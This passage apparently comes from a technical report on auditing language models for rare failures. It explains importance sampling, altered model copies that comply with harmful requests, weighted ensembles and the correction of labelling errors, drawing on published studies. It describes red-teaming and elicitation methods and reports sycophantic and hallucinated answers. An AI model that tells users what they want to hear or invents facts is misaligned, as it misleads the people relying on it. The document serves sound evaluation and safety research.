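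Their simpler method handles each position in the input separately. It uses the gradient of the target token's score to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the score, then makes the tokens that would raise it more likely to be sampled. It repeats this 256 times with 256 inputs each, weights every batch by the proposal that produced it, and averages the results. Because it treats positions independently, it can miss failures that need a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

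The other method handles combinations with a random walk. It changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that, over a long run, it more often visits inputs with a high score for the target token. It used 50% more model calls than the other methods because it discards the early part of each walk.

Wu and Hilton compared these with methods that don't search for failing inputs. The better one splits the model's internal activations into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how often the combinations would produce the target token. This turns 65,536 inputs into more than 4 billion artificial combinations, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

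| Average loss (lower is better) | One-layer model | Two-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, equivalent to random sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The position-by-position search did better on the one-layer model, and the random walk did better on the two larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But even the four-layer model is very small by current standards, and outputting a single token is a much simpler failure than making a false medical claim. Wu and Hilton also note that a search can fail entirely if failing inputs are too hard to find.

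### Scoring estimates of very rare events

Squared error is a poor way to compare such estimates because 1 in a million and 1 in a billion are both nearly zero. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate: the ratio, minus its natural logarithm, minus 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits an auditor who worries more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm.

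An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, and the search methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor would not have those true probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

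They also tested a new estimator. It treats a very rare event as a series of less rare ones, so that a chance of 1 in 100,000 becomes five steps of 1 in 10, and moves through the model's activations instead of through text. When the loss penalised both directions about equally, this method beat both search methods and the recombined activations on the one-layer and four-layer models. When the loss penalised underestimates heavily, the recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. Since the choice of loss can change which method looks best, an auditor should settle how bad an underestimate is before comparing methods.

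Both activation methods can also count activations that no actual text would produce. The benchmark is imprecise for the rarest events because even 4 billion random inputs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event. Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error of the "true" probability for such an event at about 48%.

### Using search results in a chatbot audit

Wu and Hilton observe that any method of red-teaming (deliberately looking for inputs that make a model misbehave) can become importance sampling if the researcher can calculate the weights. An auditor who asks experts or another model to invent dangerous questions can't calculate the weights, for the same reason that nobody can weight most hard test sets afterwards.

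The auditor can still use the invented questions to build a risk score. If red-teamers find that a model often confuses two drugs with similar names, the auditor can search the log for every message that mentions either drug and raise its sampling probability. The estimate then uses only messages drawn from the log, whose weights the auditor knows.

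## Rare false answers to ordinary queries

The designs so far choose which queries to sample and then take whatever answer the model gives. But a query that nearly always gets a sound answer can still get a severely false one once in thousands of attempts, and scoring queries by risk doesn't make these false answers easy to catch. An auditor has to oversample risky answers as well as risky queries to find them.

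Angell and colleagues tested whether sampling many answers to the same request reveals more failures, using 313 requests for harmful help instead of factual questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. Mistakes by the model that graded the answers may explain part of the rise. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the tested model never answered harmfully.

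### More queries or more answers per query

An estimate of μ, the average of r(x) over all queries, can miss because of the queries the auditor happened to draw or the answers the model happened to give. If the auditor draws n queries at random and m answers to each, the variance is

(1/n) × [Var(r) + E[r(1 − r)] / m].

Extra answers per query reduce only the second term. How much they help depends on the repeat rate, ρ, which is the chance that a new answer to a query contains a severe falsehood when an earlier answer to it did. This equals E[r²]/μ, and for rare failures the variance is close to

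(μ/n) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

If every label takes the same time, the auditor should draw one answer per query, because a second answer to the same query never gives more information than an answer to a new one. But some of the work often carries over between answers to the same query. Suppose a pharmacist needs nine minutes to research a dosage question and one minute to grade each answer, which matches the earlier guess of ten minutes for a full check. The best number of answers per query is then √(9(1 − ρ)/ρ).

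| Repeat rate | Best number of answers per query | Variance for the same working time, compared with one answer per query |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 27% |
| 20% | 6 | 50% |
| 50% | 3 | 80% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% |

The auditor can measure the repeat rate with few extra labels. In the even split, the labellers find about 25 severe falsehoods in the flagged group. Drawing ten new answers to each of the queries that produced them takes 250 more labels, and at a repeat rate of 5%, about 12 of the new answers would be severe falsehoods. The auditor must leave these extra labels out of the estimate of μ, because they all come from queries that had already failed.

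Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the estimated failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. Phi-4 made 100 attempts at each request in a subset of 100. It gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the requests in their original wording and to 31% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. If factual questions behave similarly, testing one wording 1,000 times reveals little about how the model answers the same question when other users word it differently.

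### Drawing answers from an altered copy

Drawing 13 answers per query won't help if each query fails only once in 10,000 attempts. The auditor can instead let an altered copy of the model, one that errs more often, write the answers, and then correct for the alteration. Let P(a) be the chance that the original model writes answer a to a given query, and Q(a) the chance that the altered copy does. With k answers from the copy,

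estimate of r(x) = (1/k) Σ [P(a) / Q(a)] y(a),

where y(a) is the label. This is the importance-sampling estimator with answers in place of queries, so it is right on average if the copy has some chance of writing every severe falsehood that the original could write.

Suppose the original model fails on a query once in 10,000 attempts and the copy fails once in 10. If the copy makes every failing answer 1,000 times more likely, each failure gets a weight of 0.001 in the estimate. In 1,000 answers from the copy, the auditor would find about 100 failures. The estimated failure rate would be 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Getting the same precision from the original would take about a million answers.

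Real copies don't raise the probability of every failing answer by the same factor. Suppose the original's typical mistake is writing 50 mg instead of 5 mg, while the copy mostly names drugs that don't exist. The copy then fails often, but it seldom makes the original's mistake, and when it does, that answer has a very large weight.

### Why long answers make the weights unstable

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The weight is therefore a product too:

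P(a)/Q(a) = [P(token 1)/Q(token 1)] × [P(token 2)/Q(token 2)] × …

Small differences between the two models compound over the tokens of an answer. A 100-token answer has a weight of 0.008 if the copy makes each token 5% more likely than the original does, and 169 if the copy makes each token 5% less likely.

To see the effect on an audit, we can keep the copy that fails once in 10 attempts but let the natural logarithm of each token's ratio vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the models typically disagree by about 10% on a token.

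| Length of answer | Median weight of a failing answer, as a share of the average | Answers needed for a relative standard error of 10% | Chatterjee–Diaconis threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length, all failing answers weighted equally | 100% | 900 | 10 |
| 200 tokens | 37% | 7,300 | 27 |
| 500 tokens | 8% | 148,000 | 120 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.7% | 22 million | 1,500 |
| Any length, answers from the original model | 100% | 1 million | 10,000 |

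At 1,000 tokens, the altered copy needs 22 times as many answers as the original model would. Most failing answers have weights far below the average, so a typical audit greatly underestimates the rate.

The last column comes from a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. They measure the gap between the two distributions by L, the average of log(P/Q) over answers that the original model writes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that a sample of about e^L is both sufficient and necessary, provided that the log weights cluster around L. If the auditor draws e^(L+t) answers to estimate the average of some quantity f, then

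average error ≤ √E[f²] × [e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log weight > L + t/2)],

where the expectation and the probability refer to answers from the original model. Both terms shrink as t grows. With only e^(L−t) answers, the weights, which should average 1, almost always average less.

This bound is too loose to use directly for a rare failure. If f is the label and the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, √E[f²] is 1%, which is 100 times the probability the auditor wants to estimate. But the theorem also applies to the original model's failing answers alone, and the table uses that version. Without an altered copy, the threshold is then 1 divided by the failure probability, or 10,000 answers, which would contain one failure on average.

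The thresholds are lower than the numbers in the third column because the variance includes enormous weights that most audits never draw. These thresholds are rough minimums, not safe sample sizes. At 1,000 tokens, the log weights are widely spread, with a standard deviation of 3.2 around an average of 7.3, so the auditor would need many times 1,500 answers. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the variance calculated from a sample can look small when the sample is far too small, so an auditor can't rely on a small standard error to show that the copy covers the original's failures.

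### Tests on hallucination and sycophancy

Angell and colleagues built their altered copies by shifting the model's internal activations while it wrote, which requires access to the model's weights. One way they kept the importance weights under control was to let the copy write only the opening tokens and have the original model finish the answer. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the sampling procedure as under the original model, so its ratio is 1. If the copy writes 20 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, the importance weight depends on only those 20 ratios.

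This approach suits refusals, because a model that begins by agreeing to a harmful request will often go on to fulfil it. It may suit factual errors less well, because whether the fifth paragraph gives a wrong dose depends little on how the answer began.

The second was to blend the two models' probabilities at every token. A blend that is half original keeps each token's ratio at 2 or below, but over 20 tokens the weight could still reach 2²⁰, about a million. An auditor who wants a firm limit can instead apply the sampling floor to whole answers, by picking the original model with probability λ before each answer and the copy otherwise. The weight is then P/(λP + (1 − λ)Q), which can't exceed 1/λ.

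Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the alteration, the switching point and the blend, and then used one copy for all the queries in a set.

Most of the researchers' tests used harmful requests, but one tested for hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It used 20 harmless but leading queries per trait on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One query asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist, and one of Llama's answers placed it in the coastal waters of the Indo-Pacific. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. The researchers compared importance sampling and direct sampling with reference estimates from 10,000 directly sampled answers per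 query.

Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, for both traits and both models. It improved accuracy most where the behaviour was rarest. Sycophancy was much rarer than hallucination on these queries, so the gain was smaller for hallucination, the trait closer to severe falsehoods. Across their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reference estimates for such rare failures are rough, since 10,000 answers contain only one on average.

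The queries were also unlike most real use. Angell and colleagues say they used small sets of leading queries because a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of drawing a hallucinated or sycophantic answer, so direct sampling could not have given them a reference to check against. They describe a test on realistic use as valuable future work. Their judge checked answers for fabrication but not for danger, and the models were small and did not reason before answering.

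### Using one altered answer per query

At 500 answers per query, 10,000 labels cover 20 queries. Twenty queries may be enough to study a few known dangers, such as questions about one drug, but they are too few to estimate a population rate, even though Angell and colleagues use such estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries.

The auditor can avoid this by drawing many queries and taking a single answer to each from the altered copy. Each label then gets the product of two weights:

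[p(x)/q(x)] × [P(a)/Q(a)].

The estimate is still right on average, and no query needs a precise failure probability of its own.

In the running example, this could help most in the unflagged group, which contributes most of the variance in the even split. Suppose that the original fails on each unflagged query once in 100,000 attempts and the copy once in 1,000, and that the weights are as uneven as those of the 200-token answers in the table. If the copy answers the 5,000 unflagged queries and the original answers the flagged ones, the relative standard error of the whole audit falls from 44% to 21%.

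The same rate could also arise if 1 unflagged query in 100,000 failed every time, because the model had learned something false, and the others never failed. The copy can't make those failures more common. It only adds uneven weights, which raise the relative standard error from 44% to 110%. With a floor of λ = 0.5 on whole answers, the error would be at most 24% in the first case and 59% in the second.

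A chatbot probably makes some errors consistently and others only occasionally. Many common errors seem to be consistent, since GPT-3.5 often got every wording of a question wrong in the HalluciBot data. Nobody has measured how often current models repeat severe falsehoods, so an auditor should measure the repeat rate before paying for an altered copy of the model.

The method also needs newly generated answers rather than logged ones, and the probability of each answer under both models. The original model must generate its answers under the same conditions as the live product, including any search results in the prompt. In practice, only developers and auditors with deep access can use the method, except on models with public weights.

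### Reallocating effort among half-written answers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues use only the original model, with no altered copy. The model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, the method groups the half-written answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies some from the groups that seem more likely to fail, and drops some from the others. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

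Suppose there are 1,000 half-written answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look risky. The method might continue 500 copies drawn from those 10 and 500 drawn from the other 990. Each risky copy then has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.00198. If four of the risky copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.00008, or 0.8 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average however the method forms the groups, because every token comes from the original model.

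The researchers tested this on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. In a reference sample of about a million stories for one prompt, about 1.2 in 100,000 were toxic. With 14,336 stories per run, the two best ways of grouping were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Both used the model's activations early on and a toxicity score later. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, estimates varied between runs by more than the rate itself.

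On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per run, the average estimates were 14–26% away from the reference in the three categories in the paper's main comparison. Estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues were 31–129% away. These failures were fairly common, at 0.25% to 3.8% of answers, and each average came from only five runs.

An auditor may find the flexibility of weighted ensemble sampling more useful than its speed. After generating the stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event about 6.6 times as common, and reused the same samples. The weighted ensemble estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low, because the altered copy had concentrated on the original, narrower event. An auditor who used that method and later lowered the severity threshold would face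 the same problem.

The method needs early signs that an answer is going wrong. An answer that has reached "the usual dose is" has the same text whether 5 mg or 50 mg comes next, so the method can help little with sudden errors unless the model's activations reveal them in advance.

### Training a better altered copy

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the altered copy but train it in rounds. Each round pushes the copy towards the event and penalises it for departing from the original's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the weights become too uneven. This directly addresses the two parts of the variance, which for N answers is

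(r²/N) × [(1 − s)/s + D/s],

where r is the original's failure probability, s is the copy's, and D measures how unevenly the copy raises the different failing answers. Raising s helps only if D stays small.

The researchers tested 319 events, none involving false statements, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a given word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, chosen because the researchers could calculate the true probability of such events down to about 1 in a billion. Others required several words or a high score from a profanity classifier.

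For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts, the trained copy needed about 1,100 texts to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including the computation used for training, the trained copy was still about 950 times more efficient.

Near the example's overall rate, however, direct sampling can take less computing. For a three-word sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the trained copy needed 256 texts and direct sampling needed 29,000, but training took so much computing that direct sampling used less than half as much. When experts do the labelling, computing is the smaller expense, so the saving in texts might matter more. But training a copy for one word took 38,400 texts, and the method checks each of them for the event. The method also needs a signal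 that rises smoothly as the model approaches failure. The probability of the wrong number could serve for a known error, such as one wrong dose, but there is no obvious signal for dangerous errors that nobody has thought of.

### Rewriting answers step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample answers with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer is a modification of the one before. The method cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores on the property being studied. It runs the chain at several strengths of this preference, then combines the results to recover the original model's probabilities.

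Researchers tested the readability and the overall probability of 100-token stories from a model with 8 million parameters. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chain reached scores that 4.2 million direct samples never produced, and it estimated densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. There is no independent reference for checking these extreme estimates. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly their full value, so the researchers claim only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

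The chain needs only the model's completions, not its weights, so it would suit an outside auditor. But it scored millions of stories, so the scoring has to be automatic, and a yes/no label for severe falsehoods would not guide the chain toward them. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on their word events, it was accurate at moderate frequencies but found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

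### Extrapolating from altered models

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, extrapolate instead of weighting samples. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and measure how often each blend complies. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in roughly a straight line as the blend moves towards the original model. They fit the line where compliance is common enough to count, and extend it to estimate the original model's rate.

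They tested this on requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. The saving applies to sorting requests, not to measuring their compliance rates.

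No theorem guarantees that the line stays straight, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may bend in other settings. If the true curve dropped more steeply near the original model, the method would overestimate the rate, and more samples would not correct the error. An auditor could still use the extrapolated rates as a risk score. Errors in the line would then make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

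## Labelling the sample and stating the uncertainty

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise, but wrong labels bias it. Oversampling also makes some labels count much more than others, so one mistake on a heavily weighted answer can outweigh dozens of correct labels.

### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest has run the whole procedure behind its estimate of prohibited views, from sampling to a published interval, every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues give each image or video a sampling weight

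v = Cᵃ × (sᵇ + ε),

where C is the number of views that day, s is the risk score and ε is a small constant that keeps every item eligible. In production, a and b are both 1. The streaming draw described earlier then picks the day's sample.

With both exponents at 1, the views cancel out of the importance weight. A widely seen item stands for more views but is also more likely to enter the sample, which leaves a weight proportional to 1/(s + ε). An item with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. The system uses the ratio estimator. For the standard error, it computes a residual for each item, e = w × (y − estimate), and then

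standard error ≈ √(Σ e²) / Σ w.

The published 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Dobi and colleagues tested the exponent b on a simulated population in which 0.5% of items were violations, using 10,000 labels. Raising b from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At b = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at b = 1, because a few violations with low scores had very large weights. The square-root rule predicts this. For low scores in the simulated population, the square root of an item's chance of being a violation rises as roughly the 2.25th power of the score, so an exponent of 4 is too high.

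In production, adding the risk score to sampling by views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5–6.5%. An auditor of falsehoods probably couldn't detect changes that small. At the example's rate of 1.098 per 10,000, 100,000 labels a day and an 11.4-fold rise would yield about 125 severe falsehoods a day, enough to detect a weekly change of 13% at best. The violations Pinterest measures are presumably more common than severe falsehoods.

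### How Pinterest checks its labels

A language model that can read images labels each item. It receives the item and a policy description of about 3,000 tokens, and returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence level. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs about 95% less per label than human review and handles over a million items a day.

Before a new measurement goes live, the team compares the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers and requires the difference to fall within set limits. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference set behind these checks, which is labelled by specialists in the policy. The team tests the model on newly added reference items to see whether it can handle new kinds of content. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. The results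 should stay the same, so a change points to a technical fault.

The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In one test by Tian and colleagues, GPT-5 with a balanced prompt caught a share of violations 13.5 percentage points higher than a single non-expert reviewer did, but its false-alarm rate was also 16.5 points higher. With a prompt designed to minimise false alarms, the share it caught was 10.3 points lower than the reviewer's, and its false-alarm rate was 0.5 points lower. Pinterest favours prompts with few false alarms because false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare.

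Majority voting also helps. In one policy area, a vote among three models had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below a single reviewer's. Two of the models had the same rate as the vote and none had a lower one, but the vote caught more violations than either of the two. The reviewer's false-alarm rate on this set was therefore at least 2.7%. Reference sets contain many borderline cases, so the reviewer's rate on ordinary content is probably much lower, but measuring severe falsehoods requires a rate hundreds of times lower still.

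### Why falsehoods cost more to label

Pinterest's labeller can usually decide from the image, its text and the policy. To judge a factual claim, a labeller also needs a reliable source, which may not exist or may be out of date. One Pinterest label also covers every view of an image, possibly a million, while a chatbot usually writes each answer for one user.

An answer typically contains several claims. A chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows an average of 5.9 to 7.7 correct claims per response for four models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier. At about seven claims each, 10,000 answers contain 70,000 claims, and the earlier guess of ten minutes per answer would leave under a minute and a half per claim. If one wrongly flagged claim is enough to flag the whole answer, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 answers also requires a rate of about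 1 in 7,000 claims.

The cost of human labels limits what researchers can check. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages, but the budget covered human labels in only five. Human labels are also imperfect. Even with a Wikipedia page to check each answer against, the study's annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels more than with one another.

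A model used to label falsehoods may make the same errors as the model being audited. If both learned the same wrong dose for a drug, the labeller will mark it as correct. Running the labeller several times won't expose the error, so it needs access to reference works, and people should check its labels on the most dangerous topics.

The labeller also needs to see the whole conversation. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders. In one test, the user fills the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and then asks the agent to confirm the order. The reply can look harmless to a labeller who doesn't know what is in the cart. Similarly, a dose that is right for most adults may be dangerous for someone who mentioned kidney disease three messages earlier.

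### How false alarms swamp a rare rate

Suppose the labellers catch every severe falsehood but also wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 sound answers as severely false. In the even split, the results would on average be as follows:

| | Flagged group | Unflagged group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Importance weight | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Real severe falsehoods found | 25 | 0.05 |
| False alarms | 5 | 5 |
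| Added to the estimate by real ones, per 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Added to the estimate by false alarms, per 10,000 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

The five false alarms in the unflagged group alone raise the estimate to 10.9 per 10,000, nearly ten times the true rate. The five in the flagged group add little.

Oversampling doesn't cause this bias. In a random sample of 10,000, the labellers would raise about ten false alarms and find one real case, and the average estimate would be just as wrong. If a labeller catches a share s of severe falsehoods and raises false alarms on a share f of the other answers, the measured rate under any design averages

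measured rate = s μ + f (1 − μ).

Missing half the severe falsehoods halves the estimate, but false alarms can cause a much larger error, because they add roughly f/μ times the true rate. Dobi and colleagues point out that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the positives false when the violation rate is also 0.1%. In the example, about nine in ten positives in a random sample would be false.

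Oversampling does make the problem easier to fix, because the auditor knows which five labels now account for 88% of the estimate. Pinterest does something similar when its estimate jumps. Before accepting the change as real, the team relabels the same items and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to specialists.

### Checking positives and negatives again

The auditor should have a second expert check every positive. In the example, that means about 35 answers, so the expert could spend an hour on each and finish in a week. The expert shouldn't know the earlier verdicts, so the auditor should mix in some negatives to keep the expert from inferring that every answer was labelled positive.

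One extra check may not be enough. If the second expert upholds 1 in 20 false alarms, the ones upheld in the unflagged group would still add an average of 0.49 per 10,000 to the estimate, which is 45% of the true rate. A third, independent expert with the same error rate would reduce this to about 2% of the true rate. Zhang and colleagues used a similar process on one batch of conversations. Reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a sceptical verifier tried to refute each one, leaving 85 confirmed.

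Rechecking only the positives creates the opposite bias, because it can remove false alarms but can't recover the severe falsehoods that labellers missed. The auditor therefore needs to recheck some negatives too, but severe falsehoods are rare among them, which is the original problem again. Suppose the labellers miss 20% of severe falsehoods, leaving five among the 4,980 flagged answers they marked as sound. Rechecking 1,000 of those answers at random would find about one.

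The auditor can also oversample when rechecking labels, by choosing more of the answers where the labeller was unsure or where a model and a person disagreed, and weighting the results accordingly. Rechecking still won't measure how many severe falsehoods the labellers miss in the unflagged group, because the 5,000 answers there contain only 0.05 on average. The auditor has to assume that labellers catch the same share in both groups, and should state this assumption.

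Planting known errors among the answers is a cheaper way to measure what share of errors labellers catch, but it can overestimate that share. In a study by ul Islam and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote answers and inserted errors into them. The study's error detector, trained on similar GPT-4 errors, had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70 to 90 in five languages when scored against GPT-4's own record of the errors, but 59 to 73 when scored against the errors that people marked in the same answers.

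A model's verdict can also serve as a risk score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model flags 90% of severe falsehoods and 1 in 1,000 other answers. It would flag about 1,100 of a million logged answers, and 99 of those would be severe falsehoods. Experts could check all 1,100 and use the remaining 8,900 labels on a random sample of the unflagged answers. The relative standard error would be about 33%, compared with 44% for the even split. The false alarms would use up about 1,000 expert labels but, as in a pilot round, wouldn't bias the estimate.

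### Correcting the rate with a formula

Instead of finding the wrong labels, the auditor can estimate how often they occur and correct the overall rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language models that grade other models. Solving the equation for the measured rate gives

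μ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

In the example, with s = 1 and f = 0.001, the measured rate is 11.1 per 10,000, and the formula returns exactly the true rate, 1.098 per 10,000. But the auditor has to estimate f, and because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. If the auditor estimates f as 0.0009, the corrected rate is 2.1 per 10,000, nearly twice the true rate. If the estimate is 0.0011, the corrected rate is 0.1 per 10,000, less than a tenth of the true rate, and if it is 0.0012, the corrected rate is negative.

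The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[Var(measured rate) + μ² Var(s) + (1 − μ)² Var(f)] / (s − f)²,

where the variances are those of the estimates. For a rare event, the term for f dominates the label-error part, so Pinterest spends most of its checking on negatives. Estimating f precisely enough to keep its contribution to the relative standard error at 10% would take about 8.3 million expert-checked negatives. Experts could measure the severe-falsehood rate itself to that precision with 911,000 random labels. The correction therefore saves expert labels only when false alarms are rarer than the falsehoods themselves.

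*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that the formula can fail even when the measured rate is near 3%. The study used a classifier to count similar pairs across reviewers of scientific papers. The classifier raised false alarms on three of the 94 negatives in its calibration set, or 3.2%. Whenever the measured rate fell below 3.2%, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers set to zero. Such a zero means only that the rate couldn't be distinguished from the classifier's errors.

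The formula also fails if the labeller flags nothing. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automated gate that Zhang and colleagues studied reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A gate that catches no defects and raises no false alarms has s = f = 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. The model behind the gate had detected many of these problems. In a later count over 220 conversations, it wrote notes on 114 defects in order confirmation or cart contents, but its scoring form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores in any case. An auditor who uses a model as a labeller should ask it directly whether the answer contains a severe falsehood, and check that a "yes" is counted in the estimate.

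The false-alarm rate must also match the target population. Suppose labellers wrongly reject 1% of sound flagged answers and 0.1% of sound unflagged ones. The average is 0.12% in real use but 0.55% in the evenly split sample, and putting 0.55% into the formula gives a negative rate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the answers for checking from the same probability design and weighting the errors the same way as the labels.

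A different correction, used by ul Islam and colleagues, multiplies the number of detections by the detector's precision (the share of its detections that are real) and divides by its recall. Precision depends on how common errors are, and errors were common in their study, where models hallucinated 7–12% of their words or word fragments on average. The invented model labeller above has a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half severe falsehoods but only 9% at the example's rate, so using 99.9% would give an estimate 11 times too high.

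### Combining expert and model labels

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting Youden's J (s − f), because the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable as J approaches zero. A high J isn't enough when falsehoods are rare. The invented labeller has a J of 0.899, higher than any judge in Fiedler's main tests, but its false alarms still outnumber its correct detections ten to one.

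Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ was more stable. It starts from the rate in the expert-labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (model's rate on the large sample − model's rate on the expert sample).

The method sets λ to minimise the variance. If the model's verdicts carry little information, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies mostly on the expert labels. With the hypothetical labeller, λ would be about 0.09, and even unlimited model labels would reduce the variance by only 8% compared with using only the expert labels from the same random sample. If the model's false-alarm rate were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the reduction would be 82%.

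A labeller's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two model judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With a single set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen formula put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. PPI++, with separate expert labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points. An auditor who compares two chatbots should therefore check the labellers on both.

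### Why the usual interval is too narrow

Even with perfect labels, the usual interval can be too narrow. Suppose the even split gives its typical result of 25 severe falsehoods in the flagged group and none in the other. The estimate is 1.0 per 10,000, and the estimated standard error is √(25 × 0.04²)/10,000, or 0.2 per 10,000. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 per 10,000. The true standard error of this design is 0.48 per 10,000, more than twice as large. The formula leaves out the variance from the unflagged group because the sample contains no falsehoods from that group.

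The interval uses a normal approximation, which assumes that the estimate's possible values form a bell curve. Here they form separate clusters around 1.0, 2.96 and 4.92 per 10,000, depending on whether the auditor finds zero, one or two unflagged cases. With one unflagged case, the interval would run from −0.9 to 6.8 per 10,000, which includes impossible negative rates.

If the example audit were repeated many times, about 91% of these nominal 95% intervals would contain the true rate. That figure depends on the unflagged rate being as low as 1 in 100,000. If the unflagged rate were 1 in 10,000, only about 40% of the intervals would contain the true rate, because in 61% of audits the labellers would find no serious false statements in the unflagged group, and nearly all of those intervals would be too low.

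### Intervals that work with few positives

The safest method is to calculate an exact Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) for each group and then combine the two. Each interval contains every rate that would not make the group's observed count surprisingly high or low. The ordinary binomial calculation applies because every label within a group has the same weight. The auditor calculates each interval at 97.5% to be at least 95% sure that both contain the true rates.

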